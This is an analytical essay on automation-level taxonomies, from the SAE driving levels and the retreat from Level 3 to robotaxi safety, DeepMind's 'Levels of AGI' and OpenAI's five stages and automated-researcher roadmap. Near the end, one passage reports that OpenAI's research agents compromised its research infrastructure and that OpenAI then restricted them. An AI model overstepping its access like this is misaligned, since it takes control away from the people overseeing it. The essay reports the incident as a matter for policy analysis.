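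For this reason SAE International considers a level alone an incomplete description of most features. An accurate description must also give the operational design domain, and SAE calls the pair a "usage specification". Usage specifications haven't caught on, presumably because one like "Level 4 below 20 km/h on a closed campus" is too long for a headline.

Templeton, in *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, compares three early vehicles that show how much the single number leaves out:

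| Vehicle | Person's role | Speed | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navia campus shuttle | None; it has no steering wheel | About 20 km/h | Limited, mostly private roads |
| Google's test car | Takes over after a non-urgent request | Full road speed | Roads that Google has mapped |
| Mercedes traffic-jam assistant | Supervises constantly | Under 40 km/h | Almost all highways |

Each vehicle beats the other two in one column. The levels rank them by the first column alone, which puts the shuttle on top. This ranking shows which vehicle needs a driver, but it is wrong for someone who wants to commute by motorway.

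### Do the levels push autonomy or hold it back?

Critics make two opposite complaints about the levels. The first is that they steer innovation toward autonomy. If automation seems to advance along a line toward Level 5, engineers will spend their money on whatever helps a car drive itself, such as better sensors, more data and faster computers. They will pay less attention to roadside transmitters, links between cars, redesigned junctions, or ways for people and computers to share the driving. Public debate suffers too, because people argue about how soon driverless cars will come and overlook which places and passengers they would help.

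The definitions only partly support this complaint. A shuttle on an enclosed track depends heavily on its surroundings and still counts as Level 4, so a company can reach that level by changing the road instead of the car. But a car that needs special roads can never be Level 5, since it couldn't go everywhere an ordinary driver can. If there is a bias against infrastructure, it should be strongest where planners treat Level 5 as the goal. Such a bias could have caused road or communication projects to lose money or staff to projects aimed at a higher level. The argument makes this plausible but includes no examples, which would be needed to confirm it.

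Templeton argues that the levels hold driverless cars back. He thinks driver assistance and driverless driving are different technologies, just as an escalator isn't an early version of an elevator. A driver-assistance system can fail occasionally because a person is watching, but a driverless car must be orders of magnitude more reliable, and he doubts that engineers can get there by gradually improving driver assistance. According to Templeton, many people at the car companies liked the levels because the levels implied that years of work on driver assistance had put the companies on the right course. Almost everyone outside the car companies ignored the idea and went straight to driverless vehicles.

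Templeton's history supports part of this, since the levels did not arrive in numerical order. Driverless prototypes finished the US Defense Department's desert race in 2005, and the Navia shuttle went on sale in January 2014, years before Audi announced a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. Google tried the Level 3 arrangement in 2013, decided it was unsafe and removed the steering wheel from its experimental vehicles. Templeton goes further and calls the shuttle the first real product. That claim holds only if one discounts the Level 2 systems that he admits were already for sale.

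His account of how the levels influenced the carmakers is less certain. He had worked for their rival, and the carmakers had other reasons to prefer driver assistance, mainly that they sold cars to people who drive. The levels may have reassured them about a decision they had already made.

Templeton (2014) was also worried about the law, and warned in *A Critique of the NHTSA "Levels" for robocars* of "a great danger the levels will turn into an official roadmap". He cited NHTSA's advice that states hold off on Level 4, which his longer critique describes as a suggestion to legalise Level 3 but not Level 4.

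NHTSA addressed its recommendations to Levels 3 and 4 together and advised states not to allow either on public roads except for testing. If a state allowed them anyway, NHTSA wanted it to require a licensed driver in the driver's seat, available at all times. Templeton was wrong about the wording, but he had a point about the effect. A Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat anyway, so the condition changes little for it, but a shuttle without a steering wheel has no driver's seat and can't meet the condition.

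NHTSA (2016) dropped this caution when it updated the policy, and said it would encourage the development and deployment of potentially life-saving technology "wherever possible". Its later guidance to states, in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, treats SAE Levels 3 and above as one group, so federal advice, at least, did not lead states to legalise the levels one at a time.

According to both complaints, people read the numbers as a path, but the complaints differ on its effect. Both could be right about different companies, since one company may aim for the highest level and another for the next one up. A carmaker could also promote Level 5 in speeches while building Level 2 cars. But if Templeton is right about the carmakers, the levels delayed the most autonomous vehicles and led to less autonomy than there would have been without them.

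### Level 2 and the crashes

In 2018, Templeton wrote that he thought the levels played "a small, but real role" in fatal crashes of Tesla cars using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He argued that if the public thinks of Level 2 as a lower grade of self-driving, some drivers will believe they almost have a self-driving car and stop watching the road. He put much of the blame elsewhere, including on carmakers that wanted to appear to be competing in self-driving.

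Canellas and Haga (2020), who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* that Level 2 is by definition a bad division of labour. The system does what it can and the driver does the rest, which is mostly watching for the system to fail. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, has to finish the job without warning if the other member gives up, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong. At the time of writing, they counted five fatal Tesla crashes, all at Level 2. They consider the crashes foreseeable, which matters for legal liability, because researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't watch attentively for long periods.

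They also cite Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale, in support. By their account, in 2018 he gave NHTSA's driving categories as an example of levels that don't suit the context they are used in.

This is a good argument against Level 2 cars but a weaker one against the taxonomy, because companies would have had reasons to build such cars without it. Templeton notes that carmakers were demonstrating similar systems in 2006, seven years before NHTSA published its levels. There is better evidence for the taxonomy's effect in US state law. Canellas and Haga mention in passing that in many states, Level 2 was the highest level a company could sell without formal regulation. Companies there had a reason to keep the driver responsible, however much of the driving their systems did. Legislators created that incentive by attaching consequences to a level, and it favours cars that drive themselves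 under supervision over cars that need no supervision.

### How drivers and experts read the numbers

Templeton wrote in 2016 that people would read the levels as a progression as long as they were numbered, whatever SAE International added to the text. This is plausible, but it is his impression. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver-assistance systems, which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published in 2018. The researchers suspected that many of these owners did not understand that they still had to pay attention, because of how many were willing to look away from the road or do something else while driving.

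The survey is evidence that people misunderstand their cars, but not that they misunderstand the levels, which some of the owners may never have heard of. A person can overtrust Autopilot because of its name, an advertisement, or the fact that it worked well for the first thousand miles. Someone who knows what Level 2 means may still get bored and pick up a phone.

There is better evidence of how one expert reads the levels. Fernández Llorca (2021), a robotics researcher at the European Commission's research centre, had read the standard closely and wrote *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* to clarify its terms. He defends the levels as "a very solid basis" and would rather improve them than start again. He suggests making the person's role more prominent, so that drivers would know they are "assisted" at Levels 1 and 2, a backup at Level 3 and passengers at Levels 4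 and 5. Yet he still calls Level 3 a perhaps necessary but undesirable "transitional step towards higher levels of automation".

Wendling defends J3016 as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public". She argues that engineers who read it carefully will find it consistent, and that its critics couldn't have the argument without the vocabulary it gave them. She is right about the vocabulary, since Templeton himself needs the level numbers to explain what is wrong with them.

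One of the committee's guiding principles was that the document should also be useful in law, the media and public discourse, and SAE International published a simplified chart of the levels for laypeople. Wendling expected an icon for the levels to eventually appear on the window stickers of new cars in the United States.

The chart's designers could draw a car controlling its steering and speed, but they found no correct way to draw who is watching the road and responding to what happens there. Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who has that duty, which is what a driver most needs to know.

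## Who planned by the driving levels, and did carmakers climb them?

SAE International published its levels in January 2014, and by July 2015 European planners had set out a timeline for them. The main chart in the *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015), from the European Road Transport Research Advisory Council (ERTRAC), plots Levels 0 to 5 against the years up to 2030. In ERTRAC, carmakers, suppliers, researchers and public authorities work out what research Europe needs. The roadmap proposed starting from the driver aids already on sale and taking "a stepwise approach to higher level of automation".

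As part of the plan, ERTRAC proposed a project to help cars get from Level 2 to Level 3, including large trials across national borders, and expected it to need 20 to 30 million euros. An EU call for research proposals, CORDIS's *Automation pilots for passenger cars*, required applicants to focus on Level 3, though they could also test some functions closer to Level 4. ERTRAC later wrote that its early roadmaps had recommended topics for the EU's calls on automated road transport and had "strongly promoted" an EU-funded project called L3Pilot. The EU therefore used a level number to help decide which projects qualified for public money, although it might have paid for much the same trials under another name.

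ERTRAC planned different paths for private cars and small driverless shuttles. Private cars would take on more of the driving over time. The shuttles, whose path was labelled "Low Speed High Automation", would do all of the driving from the start. They would begin at low speed or on dedicated routes and gradually go to more places.

ERTRAC's *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) kept this arrangement, and its section on passenger cars has them "evolve level by level". The dates in its charts are for technical readiness, which could range from a prototype demonstrated on real roads to a proven product, so a feature could meet its date without being on sale. ERTRAC also backed a scheme for grading roads from E to A by how much digital help they give automated vehicles, and described it as similar to the SAE levels. The scheme counts a little against the complaint that planners who think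 in levels neglect infrastructure.

The next edition, ERTRAC's *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2022), is organised by type of road instead, and the suitable level depends on the road. In cities, ERTRAC thought the useful applications were all Level 4, because a car that parks itself is not much help if the driver has to sit in it and watch. On rural roads, where more than half of the EU's road deaths happen, it expected fairly cheap Level 1 and 2 systems to do a lot of good and suggested paying people to adopt them. After years of planning level by level, ERTRAC was therefore able to stop, at least in part, without giving up the SAE vocabulary.

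### Targets and outcomes

Governments used the levels too. The European Commission's *On the road to automated mobility* (2018), a strategy paper that cites ERTRAC, forecast Level 3 and 4 cars on motorways by 2020. The Commission was also helping to bring this about, since the EU had set aside about 300 million euros for research on automated vehicles between 2014 and 2020.

Japan's government and industry drew up a joint roadmap in 2014 and have updated it every year since. The 2019 edition, as summarised by SIP-adus, a government research programme, gives most of its goals an SAE level, such as Level 4 for lorries on expressways. The government had also set itself a deadline of 2020 for making Level 3 legally possible, and in April 2018 it published an outline of the measures needed, according to JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association.

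China's plan is the most ambitious. *China unveils roadmap for 85% passenger NEV sales* (Li, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 experts worked on the latest edition of the country's vehicle technology roadmap. The China Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE-China) organised the experts, with guidance from the industry ministry. The Chinese news site Huanqiu gives the roadmap's targets for each driving level.

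| Who and when | Target or forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, 2018 | Level 3 and 4 cars on motorways by 2020 | Germany approved a Mercedes system for traffic jams at the end of 2021 |
| Japan, 2018 | A legal framework for Level 3 by 2020 | The transport ministry had certified a Level 3 Honda by March 2021 |
| China, 2025 | Level 2 or higher in all new passenger cars by 2030 | Level 2 cars had 62.58% of the market in January to July 2025 |
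| China, 2025 | Yearly sales of Level 4 commercial vehicles in the hundreds of thousands by 2030 and in the millions by 2035 | Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had 2,768 vehicles in September 2026 |
| China, 2025 | Level 4 widespread in new cars and Level 5 entering the market by 2040 | Too early to tell |

The European forecast was wrong about capability as well as timing. The Commission meant Highway Chauffeur, which ERTRAC defines as a feature that drives at up to 130 km/h from the motorway entrance to the exit and overtakes on the way. The Mercedes system could do none of these things. In 2022 ERTRAC listed Highway Chauffeur again, at the same speed, in its agenda for 2030.

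China's 2030 target of 100,000 Level 4 vehicles is small compared with its car market. The Level 2 sales figure implies that Chinese buyers bought about 21 million new passenger cars a year, or roughly 200 for every Level 4 vehicle in the target. The 2030 and 2035 targets also cover only vehicles in commercial service, such as taxis. Huanqiu's list has figures for Level 2 and Level 4 but no separate figure for Level 3, which is surprising because SAE-China has defended Level 3 more firmly than any other level.

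### The rise and retreat of Level 3

In March 2021 The Next Web (2021) reported Honda's claim to have released the first car certified as Level 3. Mercedes followed with Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved at the end of that year. It reached Nevada and California in 2023. While Drive Pilot was on, the driver could watch a film or play a game, and Mercedes took full responsibility for any crash.

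Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only at speeds up to 64 km/h, on congested stretches of motorway, in daylight and clear weather, and where there was a high-definition map, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技). It cost between 5,000 and 9,000 euros in Germany, and the subscription in the United States was $2,500 a year.

Suppose an American owner sat in suitable traffic for half an hour on each of 200 working days a year. Permission to look away from the road for those 100 hours cost $25 an hour, or $50 an hour if rain and darkness ruled out half of them. Probably only a few people would pay that, and they could take a taxi for part of the week instead.

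Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class it launched in January 2026 and removed it from the revised EQS, its large electric saloon. That autumn, Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, told journalists that the reason was Drive Pilot's limited practical use, and that Mercedes would concentrate on better Level 2 systems and then go directly to Level 4. In 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026), he adds that a company sometimes launches a technology too early and then has to find out again what its customers need.

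Two other carmakers had made similar decisions, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). BMW planned to stop offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and work on Level 2 assistance for motorways and cities. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready to deploy. It then shelved the system over cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand, and never sold a car with it.

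Liability added to the cost of Level 3. At Level 2 the driver is liable for a crash, but at Level 3 the manufacturer may be, so it needs backup hardware, much more testing and a larger legal budget. It has to recover these costs from a feature that owners can seldom use. The reasons companies give for retreating deserve some caution, because a company would rather blame weak demand than its own engineers. But the limits on when Drive Pilot can be used would be enough to explain weak demand.

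Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which helps from the start of a trip to the end. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. The new system is therefore at a lower level than Drive Pilot, even though it does more of the driving. On an hour's commute with 20 minutes of jams, Drive Pilot could have driven for those 20 minutes while the owner read the news. The new system can drive for most of the hour, but the owner can't read during any of it.

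Mercedes gave up a level to get wider conditions, and BMW is doing much the same. These moves fit poorly with the idea that numbered levels favour plans that raise the level over plans that widen the conditions. The numbers may still affect how people see the change. The subtitle of *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, means "a step backward as progress", which assumes that Level 3 is ahead of Level 2.

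### Is Level 3 a necessary step?

In June 2026, while European carmakers were giving up on Level 3, Zheng Yali, deputy secretary-general of SAE-China, called it the necessary route for passenger cars (Gasgoo, *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles*, 2026). Zheng accepted that robotaxis, delivery vehicles and mining lorries can go straight to Level 4, but gave three reasons why private cars can't.

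One reason was that Level 3 cars in customers' hands would record the rare and strange situations that engineers need to build and test Level 4. The argument would be more convincing if Level 3 cars went to more places. A Level 2 system that works in cities will encounter many more of the situations that make driving hard than a Level 3 system that works only in slow traffic on a clear day, and it can record them just as well.

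The legal reason is better. Lawmakers can put off deciding who pays for a computer's mistakes as long as a driver is legally in charge, but Level 3 forces them to decide. In September 2025, Chinese ministries issued pilot guidelines that make the carmaker liable for accidents while a Level 3 system is active. But the question is even plainer with a robotaxi, which has no driver to blame, so a country could also settle it by licensing robotaxis.

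Zheng also expected Level 3 to get people used to handing over control. It might, but people can get the same experience by paying for a robotaxi ride.

Chinese companies disagree about whether to skip Level 3. Huawei, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, argues that nobody can skip it, while the carmaker XPENG and the software company DeepRoute want to go directly to Level 4. However, China Daily's *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers* includes XPENG among the companies that announced permits to test Level 3 on public roads. A test permit costs much less than a product, so XPENG can keep Level 3 open as an option while arguing against it.

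By then the industry ministry had also begun approving Level 3 for pilot use in mass-produced cars, which is a bigger step than a test permit. If those cars sell well, the European retreat may have been due to slow, expensive early systems rather than a problem with Level 3 itself. If they don't, Zheng's argument will depend mostly on the law.

### Level 2 with plus signs

Many carmakers called what they were selling instead "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". These labels have no official definition, but they usually refer to a system that works on more kinds of road, handles more manoeuvres or lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but still requires them to supervise. Mercedes' new system, for example, offers hands-free driving on the motorway and navigation from door to door, even in city traffic, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Erster Hersteller in Deutschland* (2026).

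SAE International rejects labels such as "L2+" because a driver either has to supervise or doesn't. Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with machines, asked in posts reproduced by The Next Web whether "L2+" meant Level 2 and higher, an advanced Level 2, or something else. She also pointed out that nobody is responsible for defining it.

The plus sign carries some information, however. A feature that follows one lane of a motorway and a feature that crosses a city are both Level 2, and a buyer would want to know which one is in the car. A carmaker that widens the conditions its feature can handle has no higher level to announce, so it adds a plus.

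The plus in "Level 2+" is a problem because it suggests that the car is on its way to Level 3. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes the industry as turning to Level 2+ systems that "mimic Level 3 performance". These systems can mimic the steering but lack the main benefit of Level 3, which is that the driver may stop watching the road. Autohaus' *Automomes Fahren*, a report on the approval of the Mercedes system, likewise presents the system as a foretaste of the robot future. A driver who believes that may watch the road less carefully, and the better the system gets, the longer the driver will go without being corrected.

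The label "Level 2, city and motorway, hands off, eyes on" would be much more informative to a buyer than "Level 2++", and it would remind the driver that they still have to watch the road.

### Why Waymo went straight to driverless cars

Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, never sold a Level 2 or Level 3 car. Google judged Level 3 unsafe in 2013 and then chose to build a car that doesn't need a driver to take over.

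Labour costs also gave taxi companies a reason to aim for Level 4. The European Commission put labour at 60% of the cost of ride-hailing. A Level 2 or Level 3 taxi still needs somebody in the driver's seat, so it saves none of that money until the driver can be removed. Carmakers' customers aren't paid to drive, and carmakers can charge them for each bit of help they add. It therefore made sense for carmakers to work on Level 2. Both industries would have had these reasons even if nobody had numbered the levels.

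Robotaxi companies made gradual progress, but mostly within Level 4. Motional, which Hyundai backs, began a supervised service in Las Vegas in 2022 and removed the human supervisors from its commercial service on 2 December 2026, as Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. In between, its cars drove more than a million test miles in the city. The cars counted as Level 4 throughout, so removing the supervisors did not affect their level, even though it mattered more than any other change to passengers and to the supervisors themselves.

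Robotaxi fleets are now substantial. Waymo operates in 15 American markets and plans to start in Tokyo and London in 2027. Pony.ai has 2,768 robotaxis and was aiming for 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of 2026. In Guangzhou it has joined two service zones into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, which is again progress that the driving level doesn't measure.

### Is a driverless car safer than a supervised one?

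Waymo best supports the view that a higher level can be better than a middle level that needs a human supervisor. The builders of a driverless car can't rely on a person to take over at the last second, so they have to make the computer good enough to drive by itself. If they succeed, everyone on the road benefits.

Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers show fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars. Waymo counts crashes of a given severity, divides by the miles driven, and compares the result with the rate for people driving in the same places. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, while a robotaxi company has to report far more of them, so crashes that injure somebody or set off an airbag make for a fairer comparison. City streets also have to be compared with city streets, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile.

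Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 37% chance of driving its first 100 million miles without one, and about a 5% chance of driving its first 300 million without one. Having no fatal crashes over a shorter distance is some evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but not strong evidence.

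Comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers also doesn't show whether Level 4 is safer than Level 2. That would require crash rates for supervised cars on the same streets, and people tend to use Level 2 systems on motorways, where driving is safer anyway. Waymo also chooses where it operates and maintains its cars professionally, so its results could show that a carefully run fleet in selected cities is safer than average driving without showing that a private Level 4 car would be.

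In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways after some had entered closed lanes and construction zones. Waymo stopped using highways in all 15 of its markets and recalled the software in more than 4,400 vehicles, but continued to operate on city streets. An attentive driver would probably have steered away from a closed lane, though a distracted one might not have.

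The cars were Level 4 on both city streets and motorways, but a good record on city streets did not guarantee a good one on motorways. So Waymo's record supports the claim that a particular Level 4 service can be safer than human driving under particular conditions. That claim is weaker than "Level 4 is safer than Level 2", but it is the one a city needs to examine when deciding whether to license robotaxis.

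### Level 4 is still the destination

Carmakers and robotaxi companies did not climb the levels in order. Waymo started near the top of the scale, Mercedes reached Level 3 and then moved back to a lower level, and Stellantis announced a Level 3 system that it never sold. Several carmakers, including Lucid and Toyota, still name Level 4 as a goal.

Mercedes is also still pursuing Level 4. With the Chinese company Momenta, it is testing S-Class prototypes as Level 4 robotaxis on public roads in Abu Dhabi. It is also adopting a computing platform from the chipmaker Nvidia to help it reach Level 4 (Anderson, 2026, *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia*). Burzer expects production of Level 4 cars to begin only after 2030, followed by a gradual rollout.

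A Level 4 taxi that stays inside one mapped district is much closer to being available than a Level 4 family car that can cross Germany overnight. Walford reports an actuarial study's forecast that highly automated vehicles will remain a small share of privately owned cars for the next decade, so most people who ride in a Level 4 car during that time will probably not own it.

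## Do AGI level proposals describe progress or set targets?

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind applied the idea of numbered levels from autonomous driving to general intelligence. They wanted a common language for comparing AI systems, assessing their risks and measuring progress. In the original abstract, they hoped the framework would be useful in the same way as the driving levels. They dropped that sentence from the abstract of the 2024 conference version, but still use the driving levels as an example in the text.

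Morris and colleagues use one table for what a system can do and another for how much people leave to it, whereas SAE's J3016 combines a system's role and the conditions it can handle in a single number.

### What a system can do

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English competes only with people who are fluent in English. Above Level 0, which means no AI, they distinguish five levels of performance:

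| Level | Performance | Skilled adults in 1,000 who may still do better | Example on a narrow task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | No set number | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | 500 | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | 100 | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | 10 | The chess computer Deep Blue |
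| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | 0 | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one. AlphaFold is at Level 5, but only for a single task. A general system must perform at its level across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Morris and colleagues thought most earlier ideas of AGI matched Level 2.

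Morris and colleagues left open what share of tasks a general system must pass to earn a level, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. The 
choice can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 85% of the tasks in a broad test and like an unskilled person on the rest. It is Exceptional if it has to pass 80% of the tasks at a given level, but if it has to pass 90%, it is only Emerging, the same as a system that is unskilled at everything.

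"Levels of AGI" bases a system's level on its potential, whether or not anyone deploys it. By this definition, a company could build an AGI and never release it.

### How much people leave to it

The autonomy levels describe how a person and an AI share a task:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to "unlock" it | Example of a risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed | No new ones |
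| 1, Tool | The person is in control and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust |
| 3, Collaborator | Both work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person |
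| 4, Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, where the AI pursues the wrong goals |

Morris and colleagues write, "Increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." Designers and users still have to choose a level of autonomy, and the appropriate level "need not be the maximum achievable". Morris and colleagues argue that even when Level 5 cars are widely available, people may want a Level 0 car, which has no automation, to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy the drive, or cope with a failed sensor.

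### Does a separate table prevent a ranking reading?

The performance levels rank systems by merit, since a chess program that beats more people is a better one. But Morris and colleagues state that this ranking does not carry over to autonomy, and they give reasons for choosing less autonomy. A careful reader should therefore not assume that a higher autonomy level is better.

Their word "unlock," however, makes greater autonomy sound like a goal, because it comes from video games, where players want to unlock everything. It is also slightly misleading, because anyone can let a weak program run unsupervised, though it will do the job badly.

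"Levels of AGI" also uses "unlock" partly as a forecast. An AGI level unlocks an autonomy level if, once AI reaches that AGI level, people could possibly or would likely deploy and adopt that level of autonomy successfully. Reading that full autonomy is "likely" with Exceptional AGI gives a planner some reason to prepare for it and a company some reason to prepare to sell it.

The definition of Level 5 makes it even more attractive. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people, and most people would like such an assistant. But their example of a risk at Level 5 is misalignment, so they can't be relying on the definition to rule it out. A company that stops supervising a badly aligned system takes on the risks of Level 5 without getting that assistant.

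The "path" in the title is a path to AGI, not to autonomy. Morris and colleagues wanted people to think about a series of stages instead of a single endpoint, partly so that policymakers would also prepare for nearer risks. But they describe the autonomy levels as "correlated" with the AGI levels, so a reader who follows the path up the AGI levels will also move up the autonomy levels.

There is little evidence about how people read the autonomy table. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper, offers one small clue. It describes the 2023 proposal as "a series of important stages on the path toward general intelligence" and summarises it as a framework about capability and generality. The summary leaves out the autonomy levels, although Morris co-wrote both papers. If this is typical, the autonomy table may have had less influence than the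 performance table.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI put everything in one sequence. In July 2024 the company showed its staff a set of five levels, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from an OpenAI document:

| Level | OpenAI's definition | What the definition is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | How people use it |
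| 2, Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | An ability |
| 3, Agents | "systems that can take actions" | What it does by itself |
| 4, Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | What it helps to produce |
| 5, Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | Whose work it can take over |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* describes a Level 2 system as one that solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools, and a Level 3 system as one that can spend several days taking actions for a user. Executives and other senior leaders drew up the levels and planned to share them with investors. They told employees that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

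These levels measure different abilities, so a system doesn't have to reach them in order. AlphaFold aids invention, which sounds like Level 4, but it lacks the Level 3 ability to take actions for days.

OpenAI's sequence also has no obvious place for a highly capable system that is given little autonomy. In DeepMind's tables, a company can have an Exceptional AGI and use it as a consultant that answers only when asked. On OpenAI's scale, the same system would look like a Reasoner, three levels from the top. Level 3 might include any system that *can* take actions, even if nobody allows it to, but the short definitions don't settle this. If OpenAI does require agents to act, then a decision to restrict one would look like a lack of progress.

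OpenAI said in a post on X that its levels are meant "to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2024). Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reasonably asked where AGI was on the scale, since the scale was supposed to track progress toward it.

By that autumn Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was using the levels to talk about what came next. In remarks at the company's developer conference, included in the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, he said OpenAI had a levels framework because the word AGI had become "so overloaded". He thought the company had clearly reached level two with o1, its new reasoning model. He called making it more like an agent "the one next step" and said OpenAI would be able to do so before long. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's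 o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* likewise reports that he expected level two to lead quickly to level three.

He used the levels as a target, though a loose one, since he gave no date. That doesn't show that the levels gave OpenAI the idea of building agents. In 2018, six years before the levels, the company had already defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Agents also have commercial appeal, because a customer will usually pay more to have a job done than to have it explained.

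### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI later adopted goals with dates. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a research roadmap that, according to The Decoder, aimed for an AI with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that the company now calls the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years.

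OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announces that the company has met the goal for the intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation.

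People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes a few people who seemed comfortable with many agents at once and a majority who used them more sparingly and hesitantly.

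One could easily fit these goals into the five levels. The intern resembles an Agent, although it might not work for several days itself, because a task that takes a person several days might take an AI an hour. The automated researcher sounds like an Innovator. Heaven reports that Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", which sounds like an Organization.

But OpenAI doesn't mention the levels in its September post, and it seems never to have said publicly that the goals come from them. It says instead that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, help to solve alignment and build defences against dangerous systems. None of these reasons depends on the levels. Even at the 2024 conference where Altman went through the levels, he separately called a system better than OpenAI at AI research "a good milestone", without giving it a level.

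This case is some evidence that a company doesn't need a taxonomy to set a target for autonomy. OpenAI named two future states and put dates on them, which is all a roadmap requires. The levels may have made the sequence from assistant to agent to researcher feel natural inside the company, but outsiders can't tell without internal records.

OpenAI also distinguishes what it wants to build from what it will permit. Its 2026 post describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", whereas The Decoder had written of a fully autonomous one, though the journalist may have introduced the difference. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions, which limited what the agents were allowed to do without making them less capable.

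The post is less certain about the end goal. OpenAI calls progress toward safe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, important for its mission, but also writes that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue" and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. It wants governments to require companies to track their progress publicly. A company can evidently work toward a capability and measure its progress without having decided whether to reach it.

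### Should AGI be a guiding goal at all?

Some researchers object to making AGI the goal, regardless of how many stages lead to it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the idea of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps" that also exist elsewhere in AI research but that they think get worse when people talk about AGI.

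The most basic trap is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers all use the term "AGI" and seem to want the same thing but disagree about what it is. This vagueness also leads to bad science, because an experimenter without a clear hypothesis can present almost any result as progress. It also lets people present a choice of values as a technical matter. "Intelligence", like "health", already implies a judgement about which abilities are desirable, so a definition of AGI that leaves out society's aims still favours some aims over others.

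Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe another trap, the "goal lottery," in which a field adopts a goal because of money, fashion or luck rather than because anyone has shown it to be worthwhile. They point to the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Their AGI example is OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work and so, they argue, reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

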